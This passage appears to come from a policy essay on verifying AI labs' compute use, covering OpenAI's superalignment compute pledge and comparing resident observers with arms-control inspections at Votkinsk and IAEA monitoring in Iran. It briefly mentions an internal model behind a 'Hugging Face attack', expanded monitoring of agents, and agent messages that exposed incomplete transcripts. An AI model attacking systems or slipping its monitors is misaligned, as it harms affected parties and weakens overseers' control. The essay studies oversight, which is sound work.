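OpenAI relied on the broader reading in the summer of 2024. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators had asked whether the pledge still stood and, if not, what percentage of compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise "over multiple years", in NDTV's paraphrase. He did not say what percentage OpenAI had used so far, and said the promise had always covered safety work across the company. On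 1 August, Altman posted that OpenAI still meant to give at least a fifth of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in Dataconomy, 2024).

The new wording is looser than the old. In 2023 OpenAI pledged the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The new phrase, "safety efforts across the entire company", could include all of that existing work. Altman also dropped the word "secured", though Kwon kept it.

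OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an account of the spending since then. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Some of the New Yorker's sources may also have spoken to Kahn. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise.

### One budget, three percentages

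Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute on the day it makes a pledge like this. It keeps buying more, and over the next four years it uses 20, 40, 80 and 160 units, or 300 in all. Half goes to research and half to serving users. Each year the company spends a tenth of everything it uses on safety, which comes to 30 units. (These numbers are invented.)

| Denominator | Units | Safety share | Meets a 20% pledge? |
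|---|---|---|---|
| Compute secured on the pledge date | 100 | 30% | Yes |
| Compute in use over the four years | 300 | 10% | No |
| Research compute only | 150 | 20% | Yes, just |

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the example, a company aiming only to meet the 20-unit total could use one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, which would be only about 11% of the last year's compute. An observer who left after the third year would have seen safety's share fall from 5% to just over 1%, but still couldn't have concluded that the pledge was broken.

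The total from which a fifth would be taken has also grown fast. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. "Secured" compute is harder to measure because it includes contracts for capacity that nobody has built yet. OpenAI's commitments to cloud companies stood at about $665 billion at the end of 2025 and run to 2030, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found that the company's projected compute bill rose by 43%, from $600 billion to $856 billion, between two investor presentations five months apart. A fifth of that bill therefore rose from $120 billion to $171 billion.

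An observer checking the 2023 pledge would need the contracts in force on the day OpenAI made it. The finance department has those contracts, and spending time with the researchers or the server racks would not be a substitute.

### Which work counts as safety

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research as well. OpenAI also planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. This would help with alignment and also give a better training signal for a commercial product. A manager could honestly classify either project as safety work or as capability work, meaning work that makes models able to do more.

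In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded the software that monitors its agents and said this used "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". That figure is unrelated to the pledge, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors. The monitoring would still fit under "safety efforts across the entire company", even though running a monitor is not research on superintelligence and may be a better use of the chips.

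An observer can at least measure how much the result depends on which work is labeled safety. Suppose 12 of the 30 safety units in the example went to work useful only for safety, and the other 18 went to work that also improved the company's models. If only the 12 count, the safety share falls to 12% of the secured compute, 4% of the compute in use and 8% of the research compute, and the company fails all three tests. Reporting both totals would be more honest than picking one.

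The observer would have to classify the work personally, since the host's tags reflect the host's own judgment. They could draw jobs at random from the log, read the code or the description, and ask the engineers how they would use the result. An agreement that banned certain kinds of AI research would face the same difficulty in classifying work.

### Where a lab's compute goes

The best estimates of how labs divide their compute come mostly from documents they prepared for investors. Epoch AI has collected the figures below. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are rougher because they rely on press reports and partly on the companies' own projections.

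| Company and period | Research and development compute | Compute for serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2026 figures are less detailed. In the first quarter OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development and $3.5 billion on the direct costs of its products, mainly running models for users. The ratio looks like the one for 2024, but the research figure would normally include researchers' pay. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, says this total covers more than serving customers,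 so it doesn't show the split between research and serving customers.

Most research compute doesn't go to the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took up 9.6% of R&D compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Of every $100 OpenAI spent on compute that year, about $26 went to serving users, $7 to final runs and $67 to other research. That research included experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that models write) and models that OpenAI never released.

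For most models, Denain and Wu divided the estimated FLOP of the final run by the useful speed of one chip to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 35% utilisation would cost about $16 million.

The exact percentages are uncertain. For GPT-4.5, probably OpenAI's most expensive run of that period, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Even with every input at the top of its range, though, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, or a quarter of the year's spending on research compute. The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

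### Why experiments show priorities first

A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so labs test promising ideas at increasing scale before they commit to a final run. By the time that run starts, they have already made most of the interesting decisions. An observer who arrives then can learn how big the run is and perhaps what went into it. With access to the job queue over the preceding months, the observer might have seen one idea go from 100 chips to 1,000 to 10,000 while others disappeared.

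One small job is weak evidence of a lab's priorities, since an engineer may have run it out of curiosity. Repeated tests at a growing scale are much better evidence, because someone senior had to approve the chips.

The queue is also what a rival would most like to read. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could get the same results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds. A host could still refuse a rival's observer access to the queue without proof.

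The host could instead offer compute totals by category, without job names. The observer would then learn much less about the company's methods but would again have to trust the company's labels.

### What a resident would need to see

According to Kahn, OpenAI's leaders at the time reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra chips, known inside the company as "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the Superalignment team when its flex requests were denied, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

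A resident would need at least the quarterly budget, which shows how much compute leaders planned for each team, and the job queue, which shows what the chips ran. If the budget gives a team 5,000 chips and the queue shows it using 500, either the team has little to run or it was not actually given all the chips it was allocated.

However, requests that leaders refuse never appear in the queue, so an observer reading only the queue would have seen a small team running modest experiments and might have concluded that the team didn't need more compute. The refusals would have been in messages and request forms, which the host can withhold.

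A resident who sat in while leaders settled the quarterly budget would hear which projects competed for the same chips and what the losing side said. But the resident would need an invitation, and leaders could agree on the outcome beforehand. The resident would also need the host's permission to see the budget and the queue, but would need no permission to hear people complain. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and he had presumably said so to colleagues long before.

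An observer abroad would have had little to go on. The senators' letter, a form of remote verification, produced a restatement of the promise. Company accounts are more useful because misleading investors has legal consequences. They lump all research together, but they can still show a broad priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, the core of its business plan. A resident could check whether the company allocates its compute according to that plan.

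### Hiring, seating and shop talk

Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned that month, though he didn't formally leave until the following May. Some press reports said he was still co-leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he wasn't, and that without him nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. A resident would have noticed his absence within weeks and could have asked who was now arguing for the team's budget.

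Insiders' explanations for the shortage were less reliable. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, which makes it sound like a result of the boardroom fight. Another said the problems had been there from the start, which suggests that the work was never a high priority. A resident who talked to only one of these people would have reported an explanation that was wrong or, at best, incomplete.

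Changes to teams are also easy to over-interpret. When OpenAI folded Superalignment's researchers into its wider research group, critics took it as proof that the company wasn't serious about safety. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the change, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. An observer who sees safety researchers move in beside a product team can't tell from the move alone whether they have gained influence over the product or lost their independence.

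The number of safety researchers at a lab doesn't closely track how much compute they get. Twenty-five people could in principle have used a fifth of OpenAI's chips, and a company can hire many safety researchers and give them very little compute. In August 2026, news came out that several senior safety staff had left OpenAI. That same month, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and kept its largest planned run on hold. An observer who only counted departures would have reported that safety was losing ground, and would have missed the training time the company gave up for it, which the job queue would have shown.

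## American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, 1988 to 2009

From July 1988 to December 2009, up to 30 American inspectors at a time watched the gate of the Votkinsk factory in the Ural Mountains, which assembled some of Moscow's most modern nuclear missiles. From 1989 they lived next to it. They were there under treaties, so the factory's managers couldn't end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. The outsiders who have worked inside AI companies so far came by invitation, and no rival government sent them.

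### Two missiles that looked alike

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them.

The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, one of the banned missiles, at Votkinsk. The factory went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. Both had several stages, sections that burn one after another, and their first stages looked much the same. The treaty expressly let each side make a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned one (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987).

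Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history of the American inspection agency, explains how hard it was to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. They travelled in similar canisters inside similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres (2.87 and 3.07 metres). In principle, the factory could have shipped an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, and nobody could have seen the difference from outside.

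Ordinary INF inspections did not cover missile factories, so each side was allowed to watch the exits of one of the other's factories day and night for up to 13 years.

### Watching the way out

Missiles of this size left Votkinsk by rail, so the railway gate was a chokepoint, a place that everything of interest had to pass. Inspectors who watched every missile leave could make a complete count for that site without seeing the production line or trusting a Soviet list of what it had made. A company's list of training runs doesn't give the same assurance, because the company can leave one off.

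The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, was designed to keep the gate a real chokepoint. Anything big enough to be a banned missile had to use one exit. The factory could have at most two others, with sensors on them, and no aircraft could land inside except in an emergency. Inspectors could also patrol the perimeter, which was 4.7 kilometres long. At the main exit, the procedure was as follows:

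1. The Soviets declared any shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile before it reached the gate, and stated whether it contained a missile or stage of at least that size.
2. The inspectors could measure and weigh any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, they had to let it go.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly held no missile, the Soviets had to show that any big container inside it didn't hold a banned one.
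4. If it did hold a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and use a scanner to see what was inside.
5. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look in.

The eight openings alone would have been a weak safeguard. In a hypothetical year when the factory shipped 80 missiles, four of them banned ones in disguise, opening eight canisters at random would have caught at least one of the four only about 35% of the time. The scanner mattered because it could check every missile.

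Each month the inspectors wrote a factual report, which both sides signed. It included the number of vehicles that had left carrying a missile at least as large as the banned type. The Americans therefore learned how many SS-25s the factory was shipping, although the INF Treaty didn't limit SS-25s.

The protocol also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic can redact an evaluator's public report, but the Soviet Union could not redact what the Americans sent home, so it had to protect its secrets by controlling what they could see. It could also reject individual inspectors.

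### The scanner dispute

The first American team arrived on 2 July 1988 and began by measuring railcars by hand. Over the following year they installed cameras, sensors in the ground, and infrared devices that recorded the outline of each passing vehicle. Up to 23 of the 30 inspectors were contractors who ran and maintained the equipment, along with interpreters, medical staff and cooks.

The last instrument was CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar to pass through. The Americans declared it ready in February 1990, but the Soviets disagreed. According to Harahan, the Soviets raised concerns about the storage of the magnetic tapes, operating procedures and X-ray safety. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Moscow Times, 2015), by the inspector Justin Lifflander, adds that they worried about the effect of X-rays on the missile's fuel and about which design details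 the images might reveal.

On 1 March a railcar came out of the factory with a missile inside, and the Soviets refused to move it into the scanner. Both sides agreed to park it in an inspection building and watch it together. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the American commander's request, and the inspectors saw three stages by torchlight. The Soviets then sent the car off without a scan, followed by two more the same day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Delegations from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that, according to Harahan, kept the scanner effective. The scanner was in use by the end of March.

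The Americans believed they had a treaty right to scan the car, but they couldn't make the host move a train. They did know about the refusal immediately, and they could carry out a second-best check on the spot.

Being at the factory also helped the Americans judge how serious the dispute was. Two American newspaper columnists wrote that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed technicians. Lifflander says the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the inspectors threw a foam football around.

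### The Soviet post in Utah

The Soviet Union got a matching post at Magna, Utah, where 22 inspectors arrived the day the Americans reached Votkinsk. They watched Hercules Plant Number 1, which until 1987 had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile. The surrounding complex still made motors for other nuclear missiles, so the Americans fenced off 185 acres to let the inspectors check what left the former Pershing plant without watching the rest.

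Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the fenced area each week. The inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether large cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of a Pershing II first stage. They also had the right to install an X-ray scanner but chose not to.

The inspection rights were reciprocal, but the Soviets could only confirm that a closed production line had stayed closed, while the Americans could count units of one of the most important new Soviet weapons.

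This imbalance later helped to end the arrangement. INF monitoring stopped at both sites on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the inspections. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a treaty in force from 1994 that limited long-range missiles. Counting SS-25s and their successors, previously a by-product of the post, became its main purpose. START also provided for American monitoring at Pavlograd, now in Ukraine, and Soviet monitoring at Promontory, Utah, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*.

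Mobile missiles are hard to count without inspectors at the factory. Brookings' *The End of START* (2009) credits the inspectors at Votkinsk with giving the United States a good count. But by 2009 Russia had had no inspectors at an American missile plant for eight years. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quotes a source close to the talks who gave this as a reason for ending the American post.

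The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Bush administration had left Votkinsk out of its 2008 proposal for a new treaty because it didn't plan to limit the number of missiles and so didn't need to count them. The omission weakened Washington's later case for keeping inspectors there, and they left on 4 December 2009. Under the next treaty, New START, each side only had to notify the other within 48 hours when a covered missile left a factory, as NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains. That treaty expired in February 2026.

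### What the inspectors never saw, and what they picked up

The inspectors could not enter the factory, unlike the inspectors who later worked inside Iran's enrichment plants. They had no right to see the production floor, the design offices or the plans for the next missile. They would see a new design only when the factory shipped it. In 2009, the head of Russia's missile forces announced through Russian news agencies that Russia would start assembling and deploying its new RS-24 missile once START expired.

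The Americans had another source of information on missile performance, the nearest equivalent to an AI company's evaluation results. START essentially required each side to share telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Brookings judged that Washington cared more about keeping this exchange than keeping the post at Votkinsk.

The inspectors also learned something about the place from daily life, though the host restricted that as well. They could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure, with permission and usually with an escort. Harahan includes a letter from Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991. She describes 30 people confined to about two and a half acres, who had to ask a day ahead to go out and were often refused. Even so, she studied the local medical system closely, because the inspectors might need it, and dined with Soviet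 officials at a country house.

During the scanner dispute, Lifflander and his colleagues learned that the Defence Ministry fined the factory for late deliveries. The Soviets told them the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay. The fines gave the managers a motive for getting the railcar out quickly that was unrelated to hiding a banned missile, and a satellite couldn't have revealed that motive.

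The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that at least half a dozen marriages came out of the Votkinsk post, where the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women as interpreters. An AI company's security department would not want resident observers to form such close relationships with its staff. None of these accounts mentions an inspector learning anything about missile design from living there, but an inspector who had would probably not have published it.

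Watching the gate also gave the Americans no information about other factories. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as the inspection agency's first director, Lajoie admitted that the one Soviet site with 30 Americans stationed outside was not the most likely place to cheat. His inspectors could visit only the sites on an agreed list, and he considered satellites and other national intelligence methods "by far the more crucial capability".

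Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the systems that verified the INF Treaty, START and New START. Each system combined several methods, and New START had no permanent post at a factory, so the record doesn't show how much the permanent post at Votkinsk's gate contributed.

### Does an AI lab have a gate?

Watching a factory gate works well for missiles because they are large, few and recognisable, and because they pose little threat until they leave. None of this is true of a trained model, which is a file of numbers and can pose a serious threat before it leaves the lab. Watching the gate would work better for the chips that train models.

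| | Missile | Trained model | AI chips in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it pass unnoticed? | Hardly, it needs a railcar | Yes, over a network or on a drive | Hardly, they arrive by the truckload |
| Can an inspector recognise it? | Yes, by measuring its stages | Not without testing it | Yes, by the hardware model |
| Is it useful before it passes? | No, the army needs it in the field | Yes, staff can use it at once | No, the site needs them installed |
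| Does missing one matter? | A little | A lot, because anyone can copy it | Very little |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes, and it would also fit on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector would learn little from measuring the file, because its size doesn't show how long the company trained the model or whether the model can break into computer systems.

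The company may also have no reason to send the model anywhere. An internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and inspectors waiting at a gate would have had nothing to inspect while the attack was happening.

A data centre's loading dock is the closest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk. Baker also focuses on specialised chips, which large-scale training needs in great numbers. Racks of these chips weigh more than a tonne each, and a few residents with cameras could count them in and out without seeing any code. The residents would first need to count the chips already there, much as INF inspectors spent the first two months of inspections checking declared missiles. These counts would give them only an upper limit on the building's computing power and, as at Votkinsk, no information about undeclared sites.

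Two other places in a lab work partly like gates. One is the cables that leave a data centre. The recording device that Cankaya and colleagues designed for these cables could help detect a model leaving, but not one that stays inside. The other place is the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to each piece of work. A large training run normally has to go through the scheduler, and the compute log is largely a record of what the scheduler did.

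An observer would learn far more from a lab's scheduler than from its loading dock, but the scheduler belongs to the lab. At Votkinsk the Americans installed and ran their own equipment, and the protocol forbade the Soviets to interfere with it. A rival's equipment on a lab's scheduler would need the same protection, and it would have to record the size of each job without revealing the experiment behind it. The Soviets had a similar worry about what CargoScan's images might reveal, but they only had to protect the design of a finished missile.

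## Iran's enrichment plants, 2021 to 2025: inspectors with and without instruments

Unlike the Americans at Votkinsk, the IAEA's nuclear inspectors in Iran have worked inside the plants they check, and between 2021 and 2022 they lost many of their cameras and sensors there. Their experience is therefore the closest thing to a test of what people and instruments each add, though an imperfect one because Iran also shut the inspectors out of some places.

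Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, by spinning uranium gas through linked groups of centrifuges called cascades. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors is 3% to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. An operator can rearrange the same centrifuges to make either fuel or bomb material.

### The tools under the 2015 deal

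In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The deal confined enrichment to Natanz and gave inspectors daily access, if they asked, to Natanz and to a second plant at Fordow. Iran also issued them long-term visas and working space near the sites, so they were almost residents. They had four other tools:

- An online enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant continuously measured how enriched the gas was.
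- Cameras covered places such as centrifuge stores and the workshops that made centrifuge parts.
- Seals showed whether anyone had opened a container or a piece of equipment.
- Inspectors wiped surfaces with cloth swabs, which laboratories checked for particles of uranium.

Cameras and seals save inspectors from counting everything again on each visit. As Baker explains, if the cameras and seals show that nobody has touched some material since the last count, that count still holds. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".

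The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped carrying it out altogether on 23 February 2021. The cameras kept running, but the recordings stayed under seal in Iran and the IAEA couldn't watch them. Iran then asked the IAEA to remove the equipment. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), one of many IAEA reports with that title, says that between 9 and 11 June 2022 inspectors removed 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use.

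Press TV (2022), Iran's state broadcaster, reported the official reason, that Iran had cooperated out of goodwill and the IAEA had treated that cooperation as a duty. The equipment did go beyond Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. That agreement stayed in force, so inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants and some cameras kept running.

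### What inspectors found at Fordow

In November 2022 Iran started making uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow, using two cascades of 166 centrifuges each. It told the IAEA how it would connect the cascades, and inspectors confirmed the arrangement on 22 November. They then began visiting more often.

IAEA inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow on 16 January 2023. Later that day, Iran connected the cascades differently without telling the IAEA. Inspectors noticed the change when they returned unannounced on 21 January. The IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023) called the new arrangement "substantially different" from the declared one and said that Iran should have declared it in advance.

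In the declared arrangement, a cascade with ordinary piping made the 60% product. Inspectors found that the other cascade was now making it, and its modified pipes made it easier to switch between configurations. The declared enrichment levels of the gas going in and coming out were the same. The number of centrifuges had not changed either, so someone who only counted machines would have missed the switch.

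The next day, during a scheduled monthly check, inspectors took swabs at the point where the plant samples its product. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began making 60% uranium in November, or when it replaced a feed cylinder. If the November explanation is right, the particles were unrelated to the new connections.

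On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected all of Fordow's 60% product since November and found its contents still at 60%. That rules out a large amount of uranium enriched above 60% in the cylinder, but not a small one. Adding 100 grams at 83.7% to the roughly 19 kilograms in the cylinder would have raised the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The FDD, a Washington think tank that had opposed the deal, thought an accidental rise to 84% was unlikely and that Iran had probably been experimenting without stockpiling the result (FDD 2023). The IAEA studied Iran's operating data and concluded on 30 March that it was "not inconsistent with" Iran's explanation. By September the IAEA said it had accepted the explanation. It had found no sign that Iran was collecting uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow or had diverted declared material.

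The equipment Iran removed would not have detected either finding, because the online monitor had been at Natanz. A similar monitor at Fordow might have shown how long enrichment stayed above 60%, which would have settled much of the argument.

The IAEA cited the episode as evidence that it can detect such changes in good time. That is fair for a change that Iran left in place for five days. But Iran made the change within hours of an inspection, and if Iran had reversed it the next morning, inspectors would probably have found nothing on 21 January.

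### What the visits couldn't replace

Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants, but they could no longer get daily access on request. In November 2023 the IAEA reported that it had checked all three plants since 21 October. It had not checked heavy water production since February 2021. It could tell from commercial satellite images that the heavy water plant was running, but not how much it was producing.

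Less frequent access also made the uranium figures slightly less certain, because the IAEA had to use Iran's estimates for material still inside the machines. In spring 2023 Iran estimated that a pilot plant at Natanz had made 16.6 kilograms of gas enriched to 60%, and inspectors measured 17.8 kilograms. Inspectors could correct this modest error once the material came out.

Inspectors could count the centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow, but they didn't know how many others Iran had made. A secret plant would need those spare centrifuges. In February 2023 the IAEA said it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate, even if Iran returned fully to the nuclear deal. It would have to set a new baseline, and it couldn't rule out that Iran had made far more in the meantime than inspectors had previously seen.

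The missing cameras only partly explain the gap in what inspectors knew. From February 2021 Iran also stopped declaring how many centrifuge parts it made and stopped letting inspectors check its stock. Regular visits to the workshops might have narrowed the gap, though a workshop can keep running at night after an inspector leaves.

The period between February 2021 and June 2022 shows the difference between inspectors and instruments more clearly. Inspectors couldn't see the cameras' recordings, but the IAEA could have checked them later against Iran's declarations. An inspector who visits later can't see what a workshop was doing months before. When Iran removed the cameras in June 2022, the IAEA thought it might still be able to check the declarations if the equipment went back within three to four weeks. Cameras returned to workshops in Isfahan only in May 2023, about eleven months later,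 and the IAEA still couldn't see their recordings.

Sealed recordings have their own weakness, because the host controls the building they are made in. After an incident in June 2021 at a workshop in Karaj, some of the IAEA's equipment was damaged and data was lost. The IAEA installed new cameras in December, but it couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between.

Iran hasn't let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

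### Who is good at what

Instruments kept an unbroken record of what Iran had declared and the IAEA had chosen to measure. Inspectors at Fordow noticed new pipe connections that no sensor was set up to detect. A sensor on the pipes could have detected them, but only if somebody had thought to put one there.

The swabs don't fit neatly into either category. Taking one was a routine task and a laboratory did the analysis, but the results provided evidence of something that had happened when no inspector was present and no instrument was recording. Swabs can also help show whether a country has declared everything it should. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes uranium particles that inspectors found at three places Iran had never declared. According to Baker, other governments had tipped off the IAEA about at least some of these places, so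 the swabs there confirmed an existing suspicion.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often stand in for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. The Iranian case supports this for checking how a plant is currently running, but not for keeping a continuous count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise notes that inspections can't monitor a site continuously.

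### The same tools in an AI lab

| Tool in Iran | Nearest match in a lab | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Online enrichment monitor | Power and current sensors on chips | They may show that chips are training, but not what |
| Cameras and seals | Seals on racks that are switched off | A running rack can change jobs with its seal intact |
| Measuring uranium stocks | Adding up the compute log | It works for chip time, but not for copies of a model |
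| Unannounced visit | Reading the code and settings of a running job | Staff can change the settings back in minutes |
| Swabs | Leftover records, such as backups and bills | The host controls them and can delete them |

Suppose a company declares a training run that teaches a model to write code, and an engineer changes the settings so that the model also practises breaking into computers. The run uses the same chips for the same number of days, and its entry in the compute log looks the same. This is comparable to the change to the pipes at Fordow. A resident who reads the settings, or hears an engineer mention the new tasks, might notice. A visitor who comes every five days might not, since the engineer can change the settings back in minutes, with no physical work.

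*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computing from prohibited computing, and concludes that monitoring has to happen while the chips are working. Software does leave records, sometimes in places nobody thought to clear. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents' messages to each other showed that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete. But a company can delete a message from its own servers much more easily than an operator can remove every particle from an enrichment plant.

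Inspectors of uranium also have the advantage that it doesn't multiply on the shelf. For each facility, they can check a simple sum:

Opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock = 0, within measurement error.

If an operator takes some uranium away, the material accounts no longer balance. Chip time can be accounted for in much the same way, so an observer with an honest count of chips could notice that run D was missing. This method fails for a trained model, because someone can copy it and leave the original where it was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier work, counts the release of a trained model's weights among the risks with no direct nuclear parallel. It also mentions that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

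Nuclear inspectors also have a rough idea of how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount needed for one bomb, though Baker notes that critics think a bomb could take much less. In February 2023 Iran had 87.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 52 kilograms of uranium-235. AI has compute thresholds, such as the EU's, but no agreed amount of compute at which a hidden training run becomes dangerous.

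Inspections would also be harder to time for AI. Baker says the IAEA typically inspects once a month, every three months or once a year, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. A campus like Abilene could pass the EU's threshold within a day, so if a treaty used that limit, monthly visits would be useless without an unbroken record of what happened in between.

Evaluating an AI model differs even more from inspecting Natanz. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can check physical quantities without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that checking an AI system's abilities requires comparable skill. An inspector can count centrifuges without knowing how to build one, but someone who tests an unreleased model for hacking ability has to be good enough at hacking to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak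 model or inadequate testing.

### Baker's case for optimism

Baker, who did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, knows that AI has no obvious equivalent of particle sampling, but he still concludes that checking rules on very large training runs could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. For each objection a host would raise, such as secrecy or cost, he looks for a nuclear case in which states accepted something at least as bad. On secrecy, for example, states let inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

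The conclusion depends on somebody developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they are computing, and on states beginning with a limited inspection system that they can strengthen later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities and then, after inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, to undeclared ones in many countries.

The safeguards record Baker reviews is strongest at declared sites. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those safeguards missed. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for such sites, and Baker knows of no major failure where a state had accepted them, though few states have tested them. Iran stopped accepting those powers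 in February 2021.

The first preparation is still unfinished. Even if the research succeeds, Baker's analogy is mainly about large training runs, and it would help an observer much less in learning what a company's internal models are doing or what its researchers plan to try next.

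## Iraq's biological programme, 1991 to 1998: experts at a site with an innocent explanation

In Iran, inspectors could measure uranium to see whether it was enriched beyond the declared level. They have no such simple test in biology, because the same staff can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for animal feed or to grow anthrax. AI research is more like biology, since a lab that trains a model to break into computers so that customers can find their own weak points would use much the same chips, code and engineers to train one for attacks.

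For nearly four years, Iraq presented a germ-weapons plant to visiting experts as an animal feed factory. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons, among others, with economic sanctions to stay in place until it did. The council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq said it had never had biological weapons, but it had made nearly all its anthrax at the plant, a remote site called Al Hakam about an hour from Baghdad. American-led forces hadn't bombed the plant because they didn't know about it.

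### Building the cover story

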